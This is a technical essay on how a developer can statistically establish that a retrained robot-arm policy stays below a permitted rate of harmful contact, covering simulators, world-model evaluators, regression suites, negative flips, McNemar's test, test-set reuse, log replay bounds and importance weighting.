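A developer who fine-tunes version A with several seeds has to decide which resulting policy to test in full. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to this kind of choice. The method compares each pair of policies separately and limits the chance of making even one wrong ranking, usually to 10%. When the data settle an easy pair, its share of the 10% passes to the unresolved comparisons. The method also chooses which policy to run next, based on which comparisons most need data.

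AnyRank needed about half as many hardware trials as a method that gave each pair of policies a fixed share of the allowed error, when both were tested on four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced benchmark that tests general-purpose policies on real robots. AnyRank can also use predicted scores from a simulator or a world model, which generates video to predict what a robot's cameras would show after given actions. Bad predictions don't invalidate the ranking, and the error guarantee held even in an experiment where the world model's scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with real performance. Good predictions helped surprisingly little. For a towel-folding task, a world model with a correlation of 0.89 reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

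This is an easy way to pick the most capable candidate, but the best of five policies may still be unsafe. Running the full safety test on all five and releasing whichever one passes also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by chance. If each candidate fails exactly 1 in 1,000 trials, the chance that at least one completes 2,995 clean trials is about 23%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer could test each candidate at 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 clean trials per candidate. The developer could instead choose one candidate by task performance and run the safety trials only on that one.

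### Replacing some real trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials cost little, but a simulator that is wrong in a consistent way will give a precise wrong answer. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes a correction called SureSim. The developer runs some trials twice, once on the robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, and then runs many more in simulation alone. The estimate of real performance is:

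average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

The second term removes the simulator's average error. SureSim then calculates a confidence interval for the real average that is valid for any number of trials, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

The experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the researchers combined 60 paired evaluations with up to 700 simulated ones. This reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim reached that width with over 25% fewer hardware evaluations than robot trials alone would have needed. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In a second experiment, with π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in hardware evaluations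 was a little over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared.

Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. This condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. Let p be the rate of harmful contact on the robot, s the rate in simulation, and m the share of paired trials in which both occur. When all three are small, the real results have a variance of about p, and the differences have a variance of about p + s − 2m. The differences therefore vary less only if s is less than 2m, which means that more than half of the simulator's harmful contacts must occur in trials where the real robot also makes harmful contact.

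Few simulators are likely to match the outcomes of individual real trials. Repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, so even a perfect copy of the scene would miss some matches. ManiGuard compared simulated and real arms and found a correlation of only 0.09 for safety violations across whole settings, and matching individual trials is harder.

Even if the simulator had matched the robot perfectly so far, the developer would still need real trials, because only paired trials can show that the robot doesn't cause harmful contacts that the simulator misses. If 60 paired trials contained no missed contact, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed contacts would be 4.9%, almost 50 times the permitted rate of harmful contact. Bringing that limit below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 paired trials with no missed contact. Each would include a real run, so using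 the simulator would not reduce the number of real runs needed.

A developer can avoid this only by making assumptions about the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* mentions self-driving car research that used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then reduces their weight in the estimate. This method can measure a very low failure rate with far fewer runs. But the guarantee applies to the simulated world, and holds in the real one only if the simulation has the right mix of situations and the right physics.

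### World models as evaluators

World models could make simulation easier to set up, because they need only an opening image instead of a hand-built scene. But they learn mostly from recordings of successful robot runs, which is a weakness in a safety test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several world models on 100 recorded runs from a standard dataset and 100 failed ones. They estimated the robot's actions from each generated video and measured the error against the actions the model had been given. For OSCAR, one of the best earlier models, the error was 60% higher on failed runs. The earlier models tended to show the robot succeeding even when its actions should have led to failure.

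Tu and colleagues reduced this bias in their own model, HF-WM. They altered the actions from successful runs, for example by making the gripper open too late, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. Its error was then only about 2% higher on failed runs than on successful ones. They also tested HF-WM as an evaluator on six RoboArena policies, with 90 sessions for each. For each session, HF-WM generated a video from the opening image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

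That is a strong result for ranking policies, but it does not show that HF-WM could fully replace robot trials of version B. HF-WM received the actions as an input, so the experiment shows that it can predict where given actions lead. To fully replace the trials, it would also have to generate camera images good enough for version B to choose its next actions from them, repeatedly, without drifting away from what the real robot would have seen.

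The correlation is also insensitive to rare events. Suppose a world model showed a near miss every time the real robot would make harmful contact. For a policy at the permitted limit of 1 harmful contact in 1,000 trials, this error would change the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The six policies' success rates differ by much more than that, so the correlation would hardly change.

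The developer could still use a world model to generate thousands of scenes with a hand near the gripper, find those in which version B appears to make contact, and try the worst of them on the robot with a dummy hand. Contacts in scenes chosen this way do not give a failure rate, but they could expose a bad update before the developer spends 250 robot-hours on random trials.

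## Building and reading a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that the developer reruns on every new version to catch behaviour that has worsened. At five minutes a trial, running both versions once on 100 cases takes about 17 robot-hours, compared with 250 for a full re-test, so a suite can expose dangerous new behaviour in version B within a day or two. How the developer chose the cases determines whether the suite can also support a claim about version B's failure probability.

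### Choosing the cases

Past failures are the easiest cases to choose. Version A's record contains no harmful contact, but earlier versions may have caused some during development, and version A may have had near misses. Hazard analysis supplies more cases, such as a hand reaching across the gripper's path, which the developer can stage with a dummy hand. The developer can also draw cases at random from the operating conditions. The random cases belong on a separate list because only they can support a claim about how often version B will fail.

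Robot companies seem to publish little about how they test one release against the last, but the robotaxi company Waymo has described part of its practice. It uses a collection of driving scenarios to evaluate new software releases in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads (Waymo, 2022). Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, describe the scenarios as conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. According to The Robot Report, the scenarios come from the company's own driving, police accident databases, dashcam recordings of crashes and expert knowledge of the areas where the cars operate. Waymo began collecting them in 2016 and keeps adding situations its cars meet on the road.

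Waymo compares the results with those of earlier software versions and with a model of an attentive human driver. A robot developer could also use an outside standard such as the driver model, because comparing versions A and B would not reveal a case that both handle equally badly.

### Running both versions in pairs

Each case needs a starting state that someone can restore, including the object positions, the arm's pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. *REDIRECT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of a towel-folding policy on the same ordered list of towel placements, which varied by 2 to 3 centimetres in position and up to 5 degrees in angle.

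The developer then runs versions A and B back to back from each starting state, so that dim light or a worn gripper pad affects both. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, ran 4,800 trials on a real arm this way. They used the same random noise to generate actions in both trials of a pair, and the operator did not know which variant was controlling the arm.

The developer should write the pass rule before the first run. Sujit and colleagues counted a trial as failed if the robot ran out of time, got into a state it could not recover from, or did a different task from the one requested. Those rules measure task success, so a safety suite also needs a separate score for harmful contact and a record of whether the robot reached the hazard. If version B freezes before getting near the dummy hand, the developer should record the case as untested.

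It also helps to log more than pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested software agents and compared summaries of how each run unfolded, such as which tools an agent used. These summaries detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time in an experiment where pass/fail results detected none. For a robot arm, the log could include the closest distance to the dummy hand and the peak contact force.

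### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as:

negative flip rate = cases that version A passed and version B failed ÷ all cases.

Suppose version A passes 95 of 100 cases and version B passes 96. The total has improved, but the paired results might look like this:

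| | Version B passes | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A passes** | 91 | 4 |
| **Version A fails** | 5 | 0 |

Version B fixed all five of version A's failures and introduced four new ones, so its negative flip rate is 4%. If version A dropped objects in its five failures and version B hit a dummy hand in its four, version B is more dangerous.

Such exchanges are common in machine learning. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy. Even replacing an old network with a far more accurate one produced negative flips on about 3% of images.

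Robot policies show the same pattern. In a simulated block-stacking test, Zhang and colleagues ran a policy from the same starting states before and after ordinary fine-tuning on good demonstrations. Its overall success rate rose from 63.3% to 66.0%, but it failed from 19.6% of the starting states where it had previously succeeded, a negative flip rate of about 12% of all cases.

The losses can also fall mostly on one task. Sujit and colleagues studied policies that turn random noise into actions over several computing steps, and tested whether one step was enough. For a policy called FLOWER, using one step raised average success on four kitchen tasks from 59.8% to 63.2%, but success at closing an oven fell from 92% to 75%.

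### An exact test for paired results

In the table above, nine cases changed result. The 91 cases that both versions passed give no information about which version is better, so McNemar's exact test ignores them. It calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if each changed case were equally likely to get better or worse. With b negative flips, c positive flips, and m the smaller of the two:

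p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, m)] ÷ 2^(b+c), with a maximum of 1.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. For four negative and five positive flips, the sum is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 256, and p = 2 × 256 ÷ 512 = 1. The results are no evidence that either version has the higher pass rate. If version B had instead lost eight cases and gained one, the total would have fallen from 95 to 88, and p would be 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512, or 0.039.

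The counts matter as much as the p-value. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design neutron instruments, reports both so that readers can see how few episodes a difference depends on. For their towel test, Zhang and colleagues report 5 successes in 20 after ordinary fine-tuning, 15 in 20 after their own method, and p = 0.0129. These figures are possible only if their method succeeded on 12 placements where ordinary fine-tuning failed and failed on 2 where ordinary fine-tuning succeeded.

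Testing many tasks separately produces false alarms. Sujit and colleagues made 24 comparisons, with six policies on four tasks each. For each policy they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. After correction, the single-step setting was significantly worse in two comparisons and significantly better in one.

A large p-value does not show that two versions are equally good. For π0.5, overall success was 79.0% with several steps and 78.5% with one, over 400 trials of each, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +4.0 points. That is too wide to show that the two settings were within three points of each other.

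McNemar's test is also a poor pass rule for harmful contact. If version B started from the same 3,000 states as version A and caused five harmful contacts, all five would be negative flips and p would be 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625. The result would not be significant at the usual 5% level, yet version B's observed rate would be 1.7 in 1,000, well above the limit. In a safety suite, one reproducible harmful contact is reason enough to hold version B back.

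### Repeating each case

In Cowling's repeat tests of unchanged policies, a third of the ball placements gave a different result. If half of those changes were from success to failure, the negative flip rate was about 17% without any update. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares such results to flaky software tests, which pass once and fail the next time with no change to the program.

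One run of each version can't show whether the four negative flips in the table are real changes or chance. If version A had a 95% chance of passing each case, an unchanged copy of it would produce an average of 4.75 negative flips and 4.75 positive ones. If version A always passed 95 of the cases and always failed the other five, the four flips would be real changes.

The number of repeats depends on the size of the change that the developer wants to detect. Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for comparing two pass rates, p_old and p_new:

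runs of each version = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] ÷ (p_old − p_new)².

For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. A developer then needs 215 runs of each version to detect a fall in the pass rate on one case from 90% to 80%, but about 13 runs of each to detect a fall from 95% to 50%. Bhardwaj gives a figure of about 100 runs for a ten-point drop, which is closer to the number needed to test one version against a fixed pass rate.

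Too few runs may not show whether an agent meets the required pass rate, so Bhardwaj uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the 95% interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. For a robot near people, an inconclusive result should count as not yet passed.

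To test for harmful contact, the developer mainly needs enough runs to see one if version B is prone to it. The table assumes a suite of 100 cases and five minutes per run.

| Chance that version B makes harmful contact in a case | Runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one | Robot-hours for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 33 |
| 20% | 11 | 92 |
| 10% | 22 | 183 |
| 1% | 230 | 1,917 |

Four to eleven runs per case is reasonable for finding gross faults. Beyond about 20, the suite takes almost as much work as a full re-test. Bhardwaj saves runs by repeating cases less often when their results hardly vary, but that is risky for rare hazards. A case with a 1% chance of harmful contact will usually produce none in ten runs and so look stable.

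### Investigating a flip

When version B fails a case that version A passed, the developer should first check the video and the scoring, since someone may have put the dummy hand in the wrong place. If the scene and scoring were correct, the developer reruns the case on both versions, perhaps ten times each, and compares them using only the new runs. Including the original failure would make version B look worse than it is, because the developer chose the case for that failure.

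If version A passes all ten reruns and version B fails four, the chance of so uneven a split between equally good versions is about 4%. With three failures it is about 11%. These thresholds suit task failures such as a dropped cup. For harmful contact, one repeat is enough to treat the flip as real. Ten clean reruns do not rule it out, since a contact with a 10% chance of occurring in each run would be absent from all ten 35% of the time.

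The developer can then find how far the fault extends by moving the dummy hand a few centimetres, changing its speed or rewording the instruction, and seeing where version B starts to pass. A fault that covers half the table matters more than one confined to a single placement. The developer then adds the original case and its variations to the suite for later versions.

### What a clean suite supports

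Suppose version B passes 200 staged hazards without harmful contact. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on version B's failure probability. The developer chose those situations because they were dangerous or familiar, so their mix differs from the operating conditions, and version B may have a new fault in a situation nobody thought to include. Kusano and colleagues make a similar point about driving, where the number of scenarios is potentially infinite.

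If the 200 cases are drawn at random from the operating conditions, the zero-failure bound applies, and a run with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. That is 15 times the limit for version B. Running each case 15 times would not lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, because repeated attempts in one setup are not independent trials.

The same condition applies to sequential comparisons of two policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that stops almost as early as possible and assumes that each trial's starting state is drawn independently from one distribution. A developer who runs such a test on chosen hazards learns which version does better on that mix of hazards.

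Staged hazards still reveal faults much faster than random trials. If a hand enters the gripper's path in 1 of 500 ordinary trials and version B hits it half the time, random testing would need about 1,000 trials on average to produce one contact, while trials that stage the hand in the path would need about two.

### How a suite wears out

A suite becomes less informative as developers use its results to decide what to change. If 20 candidate policies each have a 90% chance of passing any case, and their results vary independently, the best of them will score about 95 on a suite of 100 cases by luck. A developer who releases that candidate will expect a five-point improvement that isn't real. The suite becomes even less informative if the developer also records new demonstrations of the failed cases, because the robot may learn those exact placements without becoming safer elsewhere.

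Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that calculates how large a test set must be to stay reliable over a planned number of uses. They designed it for classifiers. A team sets the conditions a new model must meet using three quantities: n, the new model's accuracy; o, the old model's accuracy; and d, the share of predictions on which the two differ. For example, n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 requires the new model to be more accurate by more than two percentage points, with the difference measured to within one point. Many of the system's users combine such a condition with a limit on d, such as d < 0.1 ± 0.01, to restrict how much an update changes the model's behaviour.

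A measured value may be too close to the threshold to show whether the model meets it. The team decides in advance whether a model passes or fails in this case, and for a safety condition the model should fail.

To measure one accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the basic formula requires

test examples = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, testing one model requires 1,843 examples. Testing H models on the same set gives H chances of error. If the developers see no results until the end, replacing δ with δ/H is enough. If they learn after each test whether the model passed, they can use the result to design the next model. H tests can produce up to 2^H sequences of passes and fails, each of which could lead to different models, so Renggli and colleagues replace δ with δ/2^H.

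| Use of the test set for 32 models | Examples, ε = 0.05 | Examples, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback to developers | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Pass or fail after each model | 6,279 | 156,956 |

Giving developers feedback makes the required test set about 2.5 times as large. That is still far fewer examples than 32 separate test sets would need, which is about 81,000 at the looser tolerance. As a compromise, the team can replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then the developers have seen only "fail", so δ/H is enough again.

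Limiting d, the share of predictions on which two models differ, reduces the number of test examples needed, because models that mostly agree can't differ much in accuracy. If d is at most 10%, comparing accuracy to within one point over 32 models with feedback takes about 67,000 examples instead of 642,000. People need to label only the examples on which the two models disagree, about 2,200 for each new model. The deviation rate has a similar role in transferring old trial evidence to a retrained robot policy.

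Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, acknowledge two limits. The formula assumes the worst case, a developer who is trying to exploit the test set, so an honest developer may need fewer examples. The system also does not handle changes in the conditions of use, which would make even an unused test set outdated.

A classifier team can label a test set once and use those labels for every later model, but a robot developer has to run new trials for each version, so reusing the starting states saves only the work of drawing new ones. Suppose the developer expects to test up to ten versions against the 1-in-1,000 limit and wants at most a 5% chance of ever passing an unsafe one. Splitting that 5% evenly across the ten versions (δ/H) means each version needs 5,296 clean trials, whether the developer reuses the starting states or redraws them.

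When states are reused, that figure holds only if the developers learn nothing except that a version failed. They would learn far more from a video of the failure, and no engineer would want to correct a harmful contact without watching it. When states are freshly drawn for each version, developers can study every failure without invalidating the figure. Random cases should therefore be new for each version, while staged hazards can stay in the suite for years to find faults.

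### Gate, audit and sealed tests

*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to policies that train on their own attempts in simulation. After each round of training, a gate compares the new candidate with its parent on the same 200 newly drawn placements. The candidate replaces its parent only if it succeeds at least as often. A separate audit set of 200 placements never influences the choice, so it can reveal candidates that did well at the gate by luck. The final tests use the benchmark's 500 official starting states and 1,000 new ones, all kept out of training and selection.

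The gate prevented large drops in performance. With a training method that tended to degrade the policy, average success on the official states of one task suite fell from 59.3% to 45.5% over six rounds when every update was accepted. With the gate, it fell only from 60.2% to 58.0%. In the worst run without a gate, success ended at 1.2%.

A gate of this size still lets small losses through. When the training program stayed the same, the difference between candidate and parent scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If that variation is all noise, a candidate that is truly 3.4 points worse than its parent passes about one time in six. In one run, a candidate won its round at the gate with 68.0% to its rival's 62.5%. The policy this run finally kept scored 4.8 points lower on the official states than the policy from a run with an unchanged training program, although the two scored almost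 the same on the new placements.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of training on the test itself. A published policy whose training had included the official starting states scored 87.4% on those states and 76.0% on new placements. Before that training, it had scored 14.6% on the official states and 20.0% on the new placements, so the official states had been harder. The group attributes 16.8 points of the official score to training on the test states, with a 95% interval from 9.8 to 23.4.

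A gate based on success rates would be far too coarse for version B. Wang and colleagues found that a relaxed gate, which allowed drops of up to five percentage points, gave final results similar to those of the strict gate. But a five-point rise in harmful contact would be 50 times the permitted rate.

The developer can still use such a gate after the staged hazards, to reject bad candidates without running the full safety test on them. The full test should use starting states that nobody has used to train or select a policy. Afterwards, the developer can study those trials and add any failures to the regression suite, but the next version will need a new random draw of starting states.

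## Replaying old trials through the new version

The old record may hold more than 3,000 results. If the developer saved what the robot observed and did at every step, they can run version B on the same observations on a computer and compare its actions with version A's. Where the actions match throughout a trial, version A's result also counts for version B. Replay therefore provides a measurable link between p_A and p_B, and it takes computing time instead of robot time.

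### The replay bound

When a logged trial is replayed, version B receives the same first observation that version A did. If version B chooses the action that version A took, the robot moves in the same way and the next observation matches the log. The same holds at each later step, so if the versions agree throughout, the trial would have had the same clean outcome under version B. After the first disagreement, the log provides no further evidence about version B, because it contains camera images that version B would not have received.

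Version B can therefore fail in a trial only if version A failed or version B deviated:

p_B ≤ probability that a trial contains a failure of version A or a deviation by version B.

The deviation rate is the share of trials in which version B would act differently from version A in at least one step. It is the whole-trial counterpart of the limit on changed predictions in ease.ml/ci, which applies to single classifications.

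Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a general form of this bound. The average rewards of two policies differ by at most R times the chance that their actions differ at one or more steps of a trial, where R is the largest total reward a trial can give. If a failed trial scores 1 and a clean trial 0, R is 1, and p_B exceeds p_A by at most the deviation rate. They also proved that the deviation rate is the same whether measured on trials run by the old policy or the new one, which the developer needs because only version A's logs exist.

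The developer has to count the trials that contain a deviation, not the steps that deviate. At 500 steps per trial, 3,000 logged trials contain 1.5 million steps. If version B differs on 0.1% of them, those 1,500 steps could all fall in three trials or be spread over 1,500, so the share of trials with a deviation could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

Each logged trial is now scored only on whether it contained a failure or a deviation. The usual binomial limits apply to the number of trials that did. The last column assumes five minutes per trial.

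| Logged trials with a deviation, out of 3,000 | 95% upper limit on p_B from replay alone | Robot-hours to rerun those trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0998% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.1 |
| 30 | 1.4% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 11% | 25 |
| 1,500 | 52% | 125 |

If there are no deviations, the developer can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for version B without running the robot. A single deviation invalidates that claim, because the bound counts every deviation as a harmful contact. Most deviations are probably harmless. For example, version B may just take a slightly different route to the same cup.

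### Rerunning the trials that differ

The developer can test the deviations to find out what they lead to. Suppose version B deviates in 30 of the 3,000 logs. The developer recreates those 30 starting states and runs version B from each on the robot. If all 30 trials are clean, version B has a clean result for all 3,000 starting states, 2,970 from replay and 30 from hardware. The upper limit then returns to 0.998 in 1,000 after 2.5 robot-hours instead of 250. If one of the 30 trials had a harmful contact, the upper limit would be about 1.6 in 1,000.

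This works only if the rerun reproduces whatever made version B deviate, which may have happened halfway through the trial. Suppose a person reaches across the table in 1% of trials, and version B deviates in exactly those trials and hits the hand in half of them. Its failure probability is 0.5%, five times the limit. If the developer resets only the arm and the objects, a person will reach across in about 1% of the reruns, and there is an 86% chance that no hand will be hit in any of the 30.

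A safer procedure is to rebuild the scene as it was just before the first deviation, with a dummy hand following the recorded movement, and let version B take over from there. The earlier steps don't need repeating because both versions would have done the same thing up to that point. But the developer must restore everything that affects what happens next, including the arm's speed and any memory the policy keeps of earlier steps. The scene is easy to restore if the object is a cup on a table, but not if it is a towel in mid-air.

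The saving depends on how much the update changed. If version B deviates in 90% of trials, the developer has to rerun 2,700 of them and might as well run a full re-test. Giving the old record any further credit would then require judging how heavily to discount it.

### Conditions on the logs

Replay requires logs that the developer did not use to train version B. A policy fine-tuned on version A's attempts may match them closely in replay and still act differently in a new trial. Training on a fleet's attempts therefore leaves fewer logs for replay. A program can keep training and replay logs separate. The one in Cowling (2026), *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, stops if a recording reserved for scoring also appears in a model's training data.

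Choosing version B by its replay results would again favour lucky candidates. If ten candidates each deviate in an average of 1 trial in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows no deviation in 3,000 logs. The developer should choose the candidate in some other way and then replay the logs once.

Many policies generate each action from random noise, so the two versions need the same noise at each step. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a 2015 paper on reinforcement learning, matches two policies this way in its proofs by setting the same random seed before each of them picks an action. Foster and colleagues instead define disagreement with independent draws, which is too strict for a random policy. A robot that chooses at random between two equally good grasps would disagree with an exact copy of itself half the time.

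If version A's logs don't include the noise or the seeds, nobody can replay them this way. The developer can easily check the replay by first running version A on its own logs. Any deviation comes from missing noise, a different processor or a fault in the replay software, and the developer should fix the cause before testing version B.

The comparison should use the commands that reach the joints, in case the developer has changed the action scale. It should also account for timing, because an action that arrives a tenth of a second later can affect a moving hand differently.

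Finally, replay carries over the limits of the original trials, including any mismatch with the current operating conditions and any harmful contacts that the scoring missed.

### Small differences in continuous actions

A retrained policy that picks each movement from a fixed list can match its predecessor exactly. But most robot policies output continuous numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes all of them slightly. For example, a joint angle of 31.402 degrees might become 31.397. If the outputs must match exactly, almost every trial contains a deviation.

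The obvious remedy is a tolerance, such as treating two actions as equal if they place the gripper within a millimetre of each other. But the replay bound relied on version B seeing exactly the next observation in the log. With a tolerance it would see a slightly different one, respond slightly differently, and move a little further from version A's path. Suppose the actions differ by at most ε in their effect at each step, and any existing gap between the two paths grows or shrinks by a factor L:

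next gap ≤ L × current gap + ε.

If ε is 1 millimetre and L is 0.9, the gap never exceeds 10 millimetres. If L is 1, the gap can reach half a metre after 500 steps. If L is 1.01, the limit after 500 steps is more than 14 metres, so the tolerance gives no useful guarantee.

Replay measures ε but not L. At each step, the log supplies version A's next observation, which in effect puts version B back on version A's path. The factor L depends on how version B reacts to situations off that path, and the logs may contain no examples of those situations.

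Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems in which disturbances die away quickly, with or without an expert in control. They proved that even in such systems, there are families of tasks where any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's recordings makes larger errors in use than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the learner cannot tell from the data which of two similar systems it faces, and corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other.

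These are worst cases, and the same work gives reasons for optimism. In a simulated example, an ordinary imitation policy drifted badly, while Diffusion Policy drifted less and did better still when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of situations also prevent errors from growing. Still, a developer can't assume that an error of a millimetre at each step will stay that small.

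To justify a tolerance, the developer would need evidence about L, which it could get by nudging the arm during real runs of version B and measuring how quickly it returns to its course. The developer would also have to compare the largest possible gap between the two versions' paths with the margin in each old trial. If version B could end up 10 millimetres from version A's path, every trial in which version A passed within 10 millimetres of a hand should count as a deviation. A tolerance is harder to justify when the arm touches objects, because a one-millimetre difference in a grasp can determine whether a cup stays in the gripper or falls.

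### Adding up differences in probability

If a policy chooses actions at random, one can compare the old and new versions' action probabilities instead of individual actions. The total-variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses the standard result that, if this distance is α, the two random choices can be linked so that they agree with probability 1 − α.

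If the distance is at most α at every step, the chance of at least one disagreement in t steps is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, or roughly α × t. More generally, the developer can bound this chance by averaging the distance at each step over version A's trials and adding up the averages.

Small distances add up over many steps. A distance of 0.00001 at each step allows the rate of harmful contact to differ by 0.005 over 500 steps, which is five times the permitted rate. Version A's bound is only about 0.000002 below the permitted rate, so the distance can be at most about 4 billionths per step.

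The method fails for deterministic policies with continuous actions, because the distance between two such policies is 1 whenever their actions differ at all, even by a micrometre. Simchowitz and colleagues make the related point that we cannot expect a learner to match a deterministic expert on this measure when actions are continuous.

### Weighting the old trials

Importance weighting keeps the trials in which the versions might have acted differently, but gives them unequal weight. A trial counts for more if version B was more likely than version A to produce its actions, and for less if version B was less likely to. The weight of a trial is a product over its steps:

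weight = product of (probability of the action under version B ÷ probability under version A).

The estimate of p_B is the average of weight × result, where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average if version A had some chance of taking every action that version B might take (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

An estimate that is correct on average can still vary wildly. If the ratio at each step can be as high as C, the weight after H steps can reach C^H. With C at 1.01 and 500 steps, one trial can count as much as 145 ordinary ones. Jiang and Xie describe a simple task with two actions and a single unchanging state. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always picks the first action, only 1 log in 1,024 matches the new policy over ten steps, so 3,000 logs would contain about three usable ones.

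The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted trials that would give the same precision. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for n trials whose weights average 1, which is n ÷ (1 + variance of the weights). When the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal with variance s², the formula becomes n × e^(−s²), which follows from a calculation in *Annealed Importance Sampling*. The table applies this second formula to version A's 3,000 trials, assuming that each of 500 steps contributes independently to s².

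| s² | Typical change in an action's probability at each step | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 2,715 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 1,104 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 55 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 1 |

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a less pessimistic rule, showing that accurate estimation takes about e^D samples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. If the log weights are roughly normal, D equals s²/2, so 3,000 trials would be enough up to an s² of about 16 instead of 8. The number of trials needed still grows exponentially with the difference between the versions.

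*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) shows how severe this problem can be. It used the records of 500 patients to evaluate a language model that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the effective sample size was 2.1. One patient carried a weight of about 317 out of a total of 500, even after the researchers had capped the ratio at each step.

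Other methods combine information from trials that pass through the same state, so they don't have to match whole sequences of actions. They help when the logs reveal the state, but a robot's cameras may not show everything that matters. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a task in which even the best possible estimator fails. An agent walks down one of two corridors that look identical, and gates along the way can move it to a known corridor. The new policy never uses a gate, so its reward depends on which corridor the agent started in, and only logs in which the agent used no gate contain information about that.

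The estimator needed 43 logged episodes to judge the new policy correctly 90% of the time when the walk had 4 steps, and 143,982 when it had 24. Seven fresh episodes from the new policy were enough at any length. Jajoo designed the task to be hard, and ordinary robot work may be much easier. But the task's old policy chooses actions based on its own history, as does a robot that carries out chunks of planned movements.

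### Why a clean record defeats weighting

A more basic problem is that version A's logs contain no failures. Every result is 0, so the weighted estimate of p_B is 0 whatever the weights are, even if the update made the policy much less safe.

Suppose a hand enters the gripper's path in 1% of trials. Version A keeps moving in 1% of those cases, and version B in half of them. Version A's failure probability is therefore 1 in 10,000, so its 3,000 trials would probably include no failures. Version B's is 1 in 200. In the roughly 30 trials with a hand, version A waited. Version B would have waited only about half as often, so each of those trials gets a weight of about 0.5. But every trial is scored 0 for no failure, so the reweighted estimate of version B's failure rate is still 0.

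The only trace of the problem is in the average weight, which should be 1 but here is 0.995, because in 0.5% of its trials version B does something that never appears in the logs. In principle the developer could use that shortfall to bound p_B, but the weights vary too much for this to work in practice. With s² at 1, their average over 3,000 trials has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, nearly five times the shortfall and 24 times the permitted failure rate.

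Many current policies don't provide the necessary probabilities. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) contrasts the two main designs. A policy that outputs actions as a series of tokens calculates a probability for each token. A flow-matching policy turns noise into movements through repeated small steps, and its probability for any particular movement is only implicit.

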